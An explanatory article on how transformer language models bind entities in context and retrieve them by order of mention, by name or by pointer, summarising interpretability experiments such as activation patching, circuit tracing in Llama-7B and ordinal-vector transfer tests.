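# How language models look up bound entities by order, name and pointer, and why lookup fails as lists grow

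## What is entity binding, and how do researchers test how a model looks things up?

Entity binding is the link that a language model forms between things that a text states together, such as a person and the food that person loves. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and the question "What does Joe love?", it should predict "jam". The words alone don't determine this answer, because "Ann loves jam, Joe loves ale" contains exactly the same words and the answer is then "ale". A model that stored only which words occurred would have to pick a food at random, and with twenty people and twenty foods it would be right one time in twenty.

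A model can name the capital of France because training has fixed that fact in its weights, the permanent numbers of the network. Joe's taste for jam exists only in the prompt, so the link between Joe and jam must lie in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text, as Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. Psychologists face a similar problem in explaining how people who see a green square and a blue circle recognise which colour belongs to which shape. *Slot Machines* (2026) suggests that without some form of binding a model could probably not hold a simple conversation.

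### The format of the task

Most of the evidence about how binding works inside a model comes from short artificial texts that researchers generate from a template. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) defines the format. An *entity group* is the set of entities that one clause states together, so (Ann, ale) is the first group in the example and (Joe, jam) is the second. The *query entity* is the one the question names, and the *target entity* is the one that answers it. In "What does Joe love?" the query entity is Joe and the target entity is jam. In "Who loves jam?" the query entity is jam and the target entity is Joe, so the target comes before the query entity in the clause. The *load*, written *n*, is the number of entity groups in the text. A group can also hold three entities. No entity occurs in two groups in these experiments, so a name always identifies a single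 clause.

Templates let an experimenter change one thing, such as the order of the clauses, and keep everything else fixed, but the resulting evidence is narrow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worked with nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights). They tested all nine on two tasks, but only two of the models on the full set of ten. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect internally, and they are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Slot Machines* notes that newer frontier models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding, because they can do a task that the models in that study could not.

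### The parts of a transformer that matter here

All of these models are transformers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give a compact description of how one works. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes two updates for every position and adds them to the vector already there:

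new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The MLP update comes from a small network that processes each position separately. Each layer adds its updates to the vector at a position, so the vector is a running sum, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Information about Joe must therefore reach the final position before the last layer to affect the prediction. Many lookup experiments intervene on the vector at that position, called the *last-token state*.

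Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, and from the residual stream at each position a head computes three smaller vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. (This query is a vector inside the network. It is a different thing from the query entity of the task.) To update position *r*, the head compares the query at *r* with the key at each position *c* by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors match, and converts the results into weights:

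weight of *c* for *r* = softmax over *c* of (query at *r* · key at *c* / √*d* + mask)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then sums the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at *r*. The mask is zero for position *r* and everything before it, and minus infinity for everything after it, so later tokens get zero weight.

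In "Ann loves ale", the state at "ale" can therefore contain information about Ann, but the state at "Ann" cannot contain anything about ale. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) argues that changing only a value that comes later in the text leaves the state at the earlier entity exactly the same. That state can still hold an address, a label that the model later associates with the value.

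### Four research tools

An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, replaces part of a model's internal state on one input with the same part from another input. Suppose the model processes "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and, separately, "Tim loves tea, Pete loves pie". The experimenter copies the states at "tea" over the states at "ale" and asks what Ann loves. If the answer changes to "tea", those states carried the identity of the food. Feng and Steinhardt ran this test with people and countries. The model assigned the first person the country from the other text, while the second person's country did not change. They also froze the states at the later tokens of the list, so that the change could act only through the replaced states. Patching one layer at a time also shows the depth at which a state starts or stops mattering.

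*Attention knockout* blocks attention between two positions without replacing the hidden states. The experimenter sets the attention mask between them to minus infinity, which stops every head in the chosen layers from passing information along that connection. Geva and colleagues introduced the method to study facts that a model knows from training, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They blocked the final position from attending to the tokens of "Beats Music" in a window of neighbouring layers. In two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% when the window was in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. A knockout that has no effect is harder to interpret, since the information may have moved before the blocked layers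 or travelled through a third token.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from an internal state. A *linear* probe does this using only weighted sums of the vector's entries. For example, researchers could collect the states at the food tokens of several thousand lists and train a probe to name the person who loves each food. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that token, but it need not be bound to the token's entity. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a control with two objects, a target and a distractor, each with its own colours. At the target's token, the probe recovered the distractor's colours almost as well as the target's own. The target led by only 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and the lead shrank to about zero within some sixteen filler sentences. By the argument from backward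 attention, an earlier entity may still play a part in retrieval even if a probe finds no value there, because the state may hold only an address.

A *causal model* is a hypothesis about the steps between input and output, written as a small program with an intermediate variable. For the list of foods, one such program first computes the place of the right clause ("second"), which is the intermediate variable, and then reads the food at that place. To test the hypothesis, researchers change the variable in the program, patch the state that supposedly carries it in the network, and check whether the program and the network give the same answer. The share of cases in which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

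A test is most instructive when the program predicts an answer that is wrong for both inputs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In the paired story, tea comes first and is the right answer. The experimenters copied the last-token state from the paired story into the run on the original. If that state already contained the drink, the model should now answer "tea". If it contained only the place "first", the model should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", and patches after layer 56 gave "tea" in all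 80 story pairs. So at the final token, this model held a reference to the answer before it held the answer itself.

This kind of agreement supports a hypothesis only over rivals that predict something else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of lists in which each candidate mechanism leads to a different answer. They illustrate the design with four people and their foods, then apply it to lists of twenty entity groups.

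### From variable binding to binding vectors

The question is older than language models. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks, then called connectionist models, lack the structured representations that thought requires. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbol system explains this by default, since its representation of a sentence contains the parts and their arrangement. But if a network represents sentences as sets of active features, the features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well, unless something records which features belong together. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, traced the difficulty to binding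 a value to a variable and proposed a way for networks to do it. To bind jam to Joe, the method represents each by a vector and multiplies every entry of Joe's by every entry of jam's. It then adds up the resulting tables for all the pairs. Multiplying the sum by Joe's vector gives back jam's exactly, provided that the name vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. This shows that a network can bind, but leaves open whether trained networks do so, or do so in this way. The wider dispute continues. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, hold that good behaviour alone would not meet the challenge, which asks for an explanation of why the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones. They also report that a prominent recent network fails to show even the behaviour.

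Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a trained language model gives each pair an abstract label, a *binding ID*, and adds it to the representations of both members. The state at an entity is then the sum of a vector for the entity and a vector for the label, and the state at its attribute is the sum of a vector for the attribute and another vector for the same label. To test this on LLaMA-30b, they estimated the difference between the first and second labels from 500 samples and used it to swap the labels on the two attributes. Accuracy, scored against the original text, fell from 0.99 and 1.00 on the two questions to 0.00 and 0.03. Guessing would have given about 0.5, so the model was reliably choosing the wrong attribute. Swapping the labels on the entities had the same effect, swapping both restored accuracy to 0.97 and 0.99, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. The labels also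 transferred between tasks. With three pairs, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the task about people and countries, where chance is 0.33. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, though they also describe one question-answering format in which the model binds in a different way.

The model still has to use a shared label to get from the question to the answer. Prakash and colleagues describe a general pattern for this, the *lookback*. The model copies one reference to two places, as an address beside the content at an earlier token and as a pointer at the question. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the content forward, which is called *dereferencing* the pointer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) sketches how the view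 of what the reference consists of has changed. Researchers first described abstract labels, then found evidence that models number the groups by order of mention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that order is only one of three kinds of reference that models use. Other papers have since used the same three-way test, including *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026).

### Three candidate mechanisms

The *positional mechanism* finds the entity group by the order of mention. Joe's clause came second, so the answer is the food in the second clause. The *lexical mechanism* finds the group by the query entity itself, so the answer is the food in whichever clause contains Joe. The *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer back to the target entity's token, here "jam". The model made that pointer from the same token.

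## How does a model find an item by its place in the order?

The positional mechanism turns the question into an index and then dereferences that index. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write this as a causal model with a single intermediate variable, *P*:

*P* = number of the group that contains the query entity

answer = the entity in group *P* that fills the role in question (the person, the food)

If a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked "What does Tim love?", *P* is 4 because Tim's clause is fourth, and the answer is "tea". If an experimenter sets *P* to 2 and changes nothing else, the answer should become "jam", although the question still names Tim. Under the positional mechanism, the model uses the name only to compute *P*. It has to compare names at that stage, since nothing else in the question distinguishes Tim from Joe. The positional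 mechanism is therefore a claim about what the model carries forward once it has found Tim's clause.

### The circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the steps through individual attention heads in Llama-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. Each of their texts describes the contents of seven boxes. One begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the question, so the model can't answer by finding the same words earlier in the text and copying what followed. Llama-7B's accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.14 for guessing among the seven objects.

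A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. Here, the components are attention heads, each at a particular token. Prakash and colleagues left all the MLPs in place because they wanted to know how information moves between tokens.

They searched for the heads with *path patching*. An ordinary patch replaces a state, and everything later in the network reacts to the change. Path patching replaces only the contribution that one component makes to one later component. For each of 300 texts, the researchers made a scrambled version with different objects, box labels and question. They ran the model on the original, took the contribution along one path from the scrambled run, and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed:

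score = (probability after patching − original probability) / original probability

A score of −0.5 means that the patch halved the probability. Prakash and colleagues started at the output and picked the heads whose direct contribution to it had the most negative scores. Then they looked for the heads that most affected those heads, and repeated the search backwards. This gave four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

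| Group | Heads | Token where it acts | What it passes on | What its output feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | 5 | the label "F" in the list | information about its own clause | values of the Position Detectors |
| Position Detector | 20 | the label "F" in the question | the place of the right object | values of the Position Transmitters |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | the final token, "the" | the place of the right object | queries of the Value Fetchers |
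| Value Fetcher | 40 | the final token, "the" | the object, "apple" | the model's prediction |

The last column matters because a head's values determine what it moves and its query determines where it attends. The Structure Readers write to the state at "F" in the list. The Position Detectors copy that material to "F" in the question, and the Position Transmitters copy the result to the final token. Up to this point, each group changes only what the next one moves. The output of the Position Transmitters then enters the queries of the Value Fetchers and directs their attention to "apple", which is the dereferencing step. The Value Fetchers take the object directly from its own token in the list rather than through the box label.

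The table counts a head separately at each token, so the same head can appear more than once among the 72. Head 23 in layer 11, for example, belongs to every group except the Value Fetchers.

Attention knockout gave consistent results. The final token needed information from the label in the question at early layers and from the right object at later layers, while blocking its attention to a random earlier token did no harm. A newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, seems to route information similarly. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked its final token from attending to the query entity in layers 11–16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%.

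### How good is the circuit?

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't provide a cutoff. Prakash and colleagues first kept 90 heads, then pruned the ones that added little. To test each head, they removed a set of related heads from the same group, then measured how much more accuracy the circuit lost when they removed that head too. Removing only one head at a time would be misleading, because a head looks useless while near-duplicates of it remain. They discarded heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

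To test the pruned circuit, they replaced the output of every other attention head with its average, so that those heads could no longer carry anything specific to the text. The *faithfulness* score compares the accuracy that remains with the accuracy of the intact model:

faithfulness = accuracy of the circuit / accuracy of the full model = 0.66 / 0.66 = 1.00

Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token averaged 0.00. The Llama-7B circuit also recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model.

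A faithfulness of 1.00 means that these heads are enough to reach the model's accuracy, but other heads may also take part. When Prakash and colleagues removed all the Position Transmitters, the circuit's score fell to 0.02 but the full model still scored 0.23. Without the Value Fetchers, the circuit scored 0.00 and the full model 0.19. Some heads outside the circuit evidently do part of the same work, or take it over when the usual heads are missing. The Position Detectors were the hardest to replace, since the full model's score fell to 0.04 without them, compared with 0.58 without the Structure Readers.

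### Object, label or place?

Faithfulness also leaves open what the heads carry. The Position Transmitters could in principle bring the object itself to the final token, or the label of the box, or the object's place in the list. Prakash and colleagues separated these hypotheses with pairs of texts. In their illustration, the original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ends "Box X contains the". The right answer is "document". A second text puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from the run on the second text into the run on the original, and varied the question at the end of the second text:

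- **Object test.** The second text ends with a question about Box B. If the heads carry the object, the model should now answer "cup", a word that the original text doesn't contain.
- **Label test.** The second text ends with a question about Box Y, which is missing from its own list. If the heads carry the label, the answer should be "pot", the content of Box Y in the original.
- **Position test.** The second text ends with a question about Box C, the third box. If the heads carry a place, the answer should be "cross", the third object in the original.

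Testing every combination of heads would take too long, so for each test and each group, Prakash and colleagues trained a mask, a set of on/off switches that determines which heads to patch. The training raised the logit of the predicted answer and penalised patching many heads. This method can find heads that have an effect only when patched together.

All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. In the two middle groups, 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried its place in the order. Patching the selected heads on new pairs of texts confirmed these roles. The Structure Readers did not respond clearly to any of the tests. They are named for attending mostly to tokens in their own clause, and what they contribute is still unknown.

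### Moving a state along the order

These experiments show which heads carry an item's place. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied how the model represents that place. They also used lists of seven boxes, and they collected the states at the box label in the question, the token where the Position Detectors act in Llama-7B. They ran principal component analysis on 1,000 samples to find the directions along which the states varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly at layer 8, a single direction sorted the states by the order in which the list mentioned the boxes, regardless of the letters on them. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5, Pythia and one of the fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

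A direction can correlate with order without having any effect on the answer. To check this, they edited the state of the first-mentioned box along the direction:

new state = old state + *α* *B*ᵀ(*B* · old state + *βv*)

The matrix *B* reduces the state to its coordinates in the small ordering subspace, and *B*ᵀ turns those coordinates back into a full-length vector. The step *v* has a fixed size, *β* is the number of steps, and *α* scales the whole edit. One of their lists has coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat in other boxes. The prompt always ended "Box Z contains the", so without an edit the answer should be "coffee". Llama2-7B gave these answers:

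| Steps along the order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Answer after the edit | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The error at three steps is typical. Each place in the order occupies a range on the axis, and the ranges don't exactly match the equal steps, so two successive edits can land in the same range or skip one. Across the whole dataset, though, each object's logit rose as the edit approached its place and fell beyond it, and at three steps the fourth object became the main answer. Dai and colleagues got a similar pattern when they replaced the fixed steps with the average difference between the states of first-mentioned and later-mentioned boxes.

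Two tests suggest that the direction records an item's place in the list rather than how far into the text its token stands. In the first, filler of varying length pushed the list further into the text, but the filler's length had almost no correlation with the states' position on the axis. In the second, a string of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") followed the first pair. If the direction recorded token position, a one-step edit should have landed among the interjections, but it still moved the answer to the second object.

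It is less clear whether the direction represents binding itself. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes occurred in the same order but were no longer related, for example with an apple in one place and Box E "somewhere else". The order code was almost as strong as before, which suggests that the model numbers entities whether or not the text relates them. But the code does contain information about which items go together. Objects and boxes that belonged together lay closer on this direction than arbitrary pairs, and distance along it identified the true pairs better than distance along other components. The model may number every entity and use matching numbers to retrieve a partner. If so, the abstract labels that Feng and Steinhardt described would be hard to distinguish from order numbers in a list with one object per box.

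This evidence also has gaps. Dai and colleagues edited only states in the question, asked for objects but never for boxes, and did not trace how the model produces the code or which heads read it.

### Why position became the prevailing account

By 2025, several kinds of evidence suggested that models find items by their place in the order. Attention heads in Llama-7B carried a place from the question to the final token, and an edit along one direction moved the answer down the list. In their later study of characters' beliefs, Prakash and colleagues also found order numbers in much larger models, including Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. In their account, the model uses the order numbers of the character and the container to look up the order number of the drink, then uses that number to look up the drink. As this account predicts, changing the states at the drink tokens in layers 33–38 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct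 redirected the lookup to the other drink.

The lists in these experiments were too short. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three groups in their main tests, and the belief stories have only two characters and two drinks. With two items, an intervention that makes the model pick a different item can only produce the other one, so it can't show whether the model represents "second" or just "not the first". A list of two also has no middle, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that the order signal is weakest.

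With seven groups, the evidence for position was weaker than the faithfulness score of 1.00 might suggest. That score measures whether the selected heads can do the task, not whether a single position variable predicts the model's answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues judge that such a variable predicted the answers poorly in the seven-box studies. Prakash and colleagues' own follow-up tests support this judgment. When they varied the wording of the second text and patched the Transmitters that carry position, the model gave the predicted object in only 16–38% of cases.

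The design of the box tests may also have favoured position. The two texts never share an object, so a pointer to "computer" from one text has no target in a text about a document, a pot and a cross. None of the tests could therefore have revealed a reflexive mechanism, which uses such pointers. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues later removed the entities that a name or a pointer would lead to, the patched models used position alone, and their answers were scattered around the correct position.

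The simplest positional account failed with twenty groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the answer probabilities of a patched gemma-2-2b-it with the predictions of several causal models, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. A causal model that puts all its probability on the item at index *P* scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. One that combines all three mechanisms scored 0.95. Much of the first model's failure came from assuming that the index is exact. When they let the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which entity in the group the question was about.

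So later work still explains lookup partly by order, but describes that order differently. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that state several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a grid indexed by the order of the people and the order of the relations. When they moved a city's hidden state across this grid, the city's logit was highest in the cell for the person and relation in the question. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, reports that the hidden state after a question encodes the relevant fact's place in the order, in a form that carries over to new texts.

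## What does the order signal count, and does it carry over to new texts?

Zhou describes the order signal with an equation for the last-token state. According to the *ordinal addressing hypothesis*, the state at some intermediate layer is a sum:

last-token state = context offset + fact address + error

The *context offset* is the same for every question about a given text. The *fact address* depends only on the relevant fact's position in the order of mention, so each position has its own vector, which is the same in every text. The hypothesis also covers the later layers. If the state is a text's offset plus the address of the second fact, the model answers with whatever that text states second.

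Feng and Steinhardt had edited the entities in the list, and Dai and colleagues had edited the box label in the question. Zhou's claim about the last token is stronger, because it means a single set of addresses should work for any names, contents and relation.

### Three predictions

Take the text "Ruby eats the tuna. Simon eats the guava." Let *c* be its offset, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the addresses of the first and second facts. Leaving out the error, the state is *c* + *a*₁ after "What does Ruby eat?" and *c* + *a*₂ after "What does Simon eat?". The change from one question to the other is

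(*c* + *a*₂) − (*c* + *a*₁) = *a*₂ − *a*₁

The offset cancels, so the change should be the same in every text, whoever the people are and whatever they eat.

When the two sentences are swapped so that Simon's fact comes first, the question about Ruby leads to *a*₂ and the question about Simon leads to *a*₁. Switching the question from Ruby to Simon therefore changes the state by *a*₁ − *a*₂, the opposite of the change in the original order. If the state encoded the name Simon instead, the change would be the same in both orders.

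The average of *a*₂ − *a*₁ over many texts is an *ordinal vector*. The third prediction is about adding this vector to the state for a question about the first fact of a new text, whose offset is *c*\*:

(*c*\* + *a*₁) + (*a*₂ − *a*₁) = *c*\* + *a*₂

The question still names the first person, but the model should answer with the second fact of the new text.

### Invariance and reversal

Zhou tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at layers 20, 22 and 15 respectively, after choosing these layers on separate texts. Zhou derived the ordinal vector from eight pairs of names and compared it with the changes for 64 new pairs by cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. The mean cosine was 0.93 in Qwen, 0.88 in Gemma and 0.92 in Llama. When Zhou reversed the facts, the cosine between the average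 changes for the two orders was −0.93 in Qwen, −0.82 in Gemma and −0.85 in Llama.

Eleven more models gave the same signs. Five were base models, so the pattern doesn't depend on instruction tuning, although base Gemma-3-4B reversed only weakly, with a cosine of −0.44. Every pair used to build the ordinal vector had named a woman first, and the new pairs also separated along a second direction by whether a woman or a man came first.

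A list of two facts can't distinguish "second" from "not the first", so the remaining tests mostly used four. For these, Zhou took each last-token state and subtracted the average over all four questions about the same text. This removes the offset and leaves the *query-dependent* part of the state. Averaging that part over many texts, separately for each place in the order, gives four templates, which Zhou used to predict the states for word sets that had not contributed to them:

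share explained = 1 − (squared prediction error / total squared size of the states)

The templates for order of mention explained 66% of the query-dependent variance in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama, while the templates for the named person explained none.

That comparison is weaker evidence against name-based coding than it looks, because the names differ from one word set to the next, and a person template could contain only what unrelated people such as Petra and Ruby share. A fairer test keeps the same four names and reassigns the facts among them. In this test, the name explained 93–99% of the variance at the first layer. At the layers of the main tests, adding the name to the order templates raised the explained share by only 7 percentage points in Qwen, 2 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. So the name dominates the last-token state in the early layers, and order of mention has largely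 replaced it by the layers where Zhou intervened.

### What is being counted?

When each sentence has one subject, the second fact is about the second person, so the order signal could be counting either names or facts. Zhou separated these possibilities with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", followed by one sentence each about Dave and Emma. Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. For questions like the one about Carol, the state was closer to the template for the fact's place than to the template for the name's place in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

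Interventions supported the same conclusion. Moving the answer from Carol's pear to another food requires a vector that starts from the correct position. Vectors that started from the fact's position selected the predicted food in 65.3%, 34.0% and 12.1% of cases. Vectors that started from the name's position never selected the food predicted for them and mostly left the answer unchanged.

So the model does not simply number the people. It is harder to tell whether it numbers facts or foods, because each of these facts contains exactly one food. Some evidence for facts comes from texts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank", where a question can ask either who loves or who is loved. The states for these texts contained roughly one component for the fact and another for the role. Their sum explained 77%, 58% and 63% of the variance, compared with 82%, 65% and 70% when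 each combination of fact and role had its own template. This result fits a count of facts, but it would also fit a separate count for each role.

Distance in tokens is another possible confound, because if all sentences are equally long, the second fact is always the same number of tokens before the question. Zhou lengthened some facts and put filler between others, then looked at cases where order and the usual distance corresponded to different facts. The answers followed order more often than absolute distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

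The relation made little difference. Zhou used six relations, including owning an animal, visiting a city and playing an instrument. In every model, an ordinal vector taken from sentences about eating and rescaled to the usual length for the new relation performed within five percentage points of that relation's own vector.

The text had to include the facts, however. When Zhou computed the change between two questions from a bare list of the names, the resulting direction selected the intended fact in at most 3.9% of cases. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' finding of an order code almost as strong in texts that left objects and boxes unrelated. Those texts still mentioned both members of each pair, and Dai and colleagues did not test whether the code in them could steer an answer.

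### One count or a grid?

When a text states several facts about each person, the grid of people and relations that Dai and colleagues found in their later study is an alternative to the running count. When they shuffled the order in which the text gave the second and third person's attributes, the grid stayed largely the same. The relation index therefore seems to record when the text first introduced a relation. A single running count would assign new numbers to the shuffled facts.

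Zhou's evidence instead favors a running count of facts over independent coordinates for person and relation. In one text, Alice eats an apple and carries a pear, while Bob eats a plum and carries a peach, with a separate sentence for each fact. Two questions about the text can differ in person, relation or both. If the coordinates were independent, the change in the model's state from Alice's apple to Bob's peach would equal the change for person plus the change for relation. Under a running count, this sum can differ from the direct change because the addresses of the facts are not evenly spaced. In Qwen, the direct vector selected the right fact in 68.5% of cases and the sum in 43.8%. Gemma and Llama showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The difference between the direct vector and the sum also partly matched the direction predicted from the fact addresses, with mean cosines of 0.38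 to 0.47.

The two accounts partly overlap. The sum and the direct vector had cosines of 0.86 to 0.89, so independent coordinates capture most of the change. The studies also fitted their codes at different tokens, Dai and colleagues mainly at the attributes in the text and Zhou after the question. Both found that the pattern of positions shifts from one kind of text to another. Dai and colleagues could read one domain's indices better with a map from another domain after they corrected for the average difference between the two. But they computed that difference separately for each cell of the grid, which is more flexible than Zhou's single offset per text.

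### Moving the address to another text

To test transfer, Zhou estimated all twelve changes between the four places in the order and added them to states in texts with new names and foods. One list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". If the model reads the question about Petra and the experimenter adds the vector from the first fact to the second, the answer should be "amaranth". There were 12,288 such cases per model, and only complete, correct answers counted:

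| What Zhou did to the last-token state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the ordinal vector from other texts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Added a random direction of the same length | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Replaced it with the same text's state for the question about the designated fact | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The *designated fact* is the one the edit should select. The last row is an upper limit, since it measures how far changing this one state can move the answer while the question still names Petra.

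Zhou also replaced the whole state with one from another text, the donor. When the donor's question was about a different place in the order, the model answered with the receiving text's fact at that place in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases. As a control, Zhou used donor states from questions about the same place as the receiving text's question. The model then gave the other fact in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases. It almost never gave the donor's full answer in either condition. The donor's people do not occur in the receiving text, so a name carried over in the donor's state could not have led to these answers. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the model also uses names when the question and the list come from the same text.

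On the same prompts, the ordinal vector did less well than the transplant, scoring 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8%. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, because the transplant also brings in the donor's offset, which should belong to the wrong text. An individual state seems to contain information about place that is lost when states are averaged over many texts.

The shared vector also works only in a narrow band of layers. In Gemma, its success rate fell from 44.3% at layer 22 to zero at layer 23. In later layers, the state contains part of the answer. In one example, the receiving text listed an apple crumble first and a pear tart second, and the answer to the donor's question was baked trout, the second food in the donor text. Gemma answered "pear tart" after a transplant at layer 22, but "baked apple crumble" after one at layer 33. The latter joins the start of the donor's answer to the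 receiving text's original food.

### How much remains unexplained

Order of mention leaves 34% of the query-dependent variance unexplained in Qwen and 71% in Gemma. In Gemma, much of the rest appears to reflect the answer. Within a single set of names and foods, the requested food explained 43% of the variance at layer 22, where the band of shared addresses ends. Better templates would not explain much more. Four addresses span at most three dimensions, which held 69%, 33% and 52% of the squared size of the changes between questions. The best possible three dimensions would have held 70%, 41% and 60%, so most of what is left must be spread over other directions.

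The explained share also poorly predicts how often the ordinal vector changes the answer. The share is higher in Llama than in Gemma, but the vector moved Llama's answers less often. Llama's ceiling of 91.9% shows that its last-token state matters at this layer, so the difference must have another cause. Between layers 17 and 21, whole donor states selected the designated fact in 30–36% of cases, while the ordinal vector stayed below 1%. Llama evidently still has a usable reference in those layers, but it isn't encoded as a difference that all texts share.

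*Shifting Mechanisms* suggests another possible reason for the gap between Qwen and the other two models, which may rely less on order. It reports the ratio of retrieval by position to retrieval by name or pointer in patched models. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.59, of the thirteen models that encode token positions the same way at every layer. Gemma-3 models vary the encoding between layers, and all nine models of that kind scored 0.53 or less. Weaker reliance on order doesn't explain why the ordinal vector worked better in Gemma than in Llama, and neither study measured both the ratio and the vector's effect on the same texts.

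Qwen2.5-7B is also a favourable case. It had the highest success rate, 84.1%, among six instruction-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The lowest rate was 34.6%, and success did not increase with model size. In Qwen2.5-3B, the ordinal vector selected the designated fact in 72.2% of cases with a plain prompt but in only 48.0% with the model's usual chat format.

The signal weakened further when Zhou moved from lists to short paragraphs. The paragraphs stated the same four facts with varied verbs, sometimes with the food first ("The teff ended up in front of Sabrina"), and had two or three unrelated sentences between them. Vectors from the lists selected the designated fact in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama, compared with 80.5%, 52.2% and 29.3% on lists with the same people and foods. It is unlikely that the models simply count sentences, because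 the vectors still worked in some of the paragraphs.

The drop does not seem to come from a mismatch between the vectors and the new format. When tested on paragraphs, vectors that Zhou estimated from other paragraphs did slightly worse than vectors estimated from lists, and the ordinal vectors from the two formats pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.81. But order of mention explained less of the variance in paragraphs than in the matching lists (45% compared with 71% in Qwen). The longest of these paragraphs had 87 words.

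## How can a model look an item up by name or by a pointer to the answer?

Order of mention accounts for only part of how these models find a fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define the lexical and reflexive mechanisms in the same way as the positional one, with a single intermediate variable each. The variable of the lexical mechanism is *L*:

*L* = the query entity

answer = the entity that fills the role in question in the group that contains *L*

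The variable of the reflexive mechanism is *R*:

*R* = the target entity

answer = *R* if it occurs in the text, and otherwise nothing

For "What does Tim love?", *L* is "Tim" and *R* is "tea", and both mechanisms give "tea". Their answers differ when an experimenter changes the variable. Setting *L* to "Ann" should make the model answer with whatever Ann loves in the text. Setting *R* to "pie" should make it answer "pie", whoever loves it, and should have no effect if the text doesn't mention pie.

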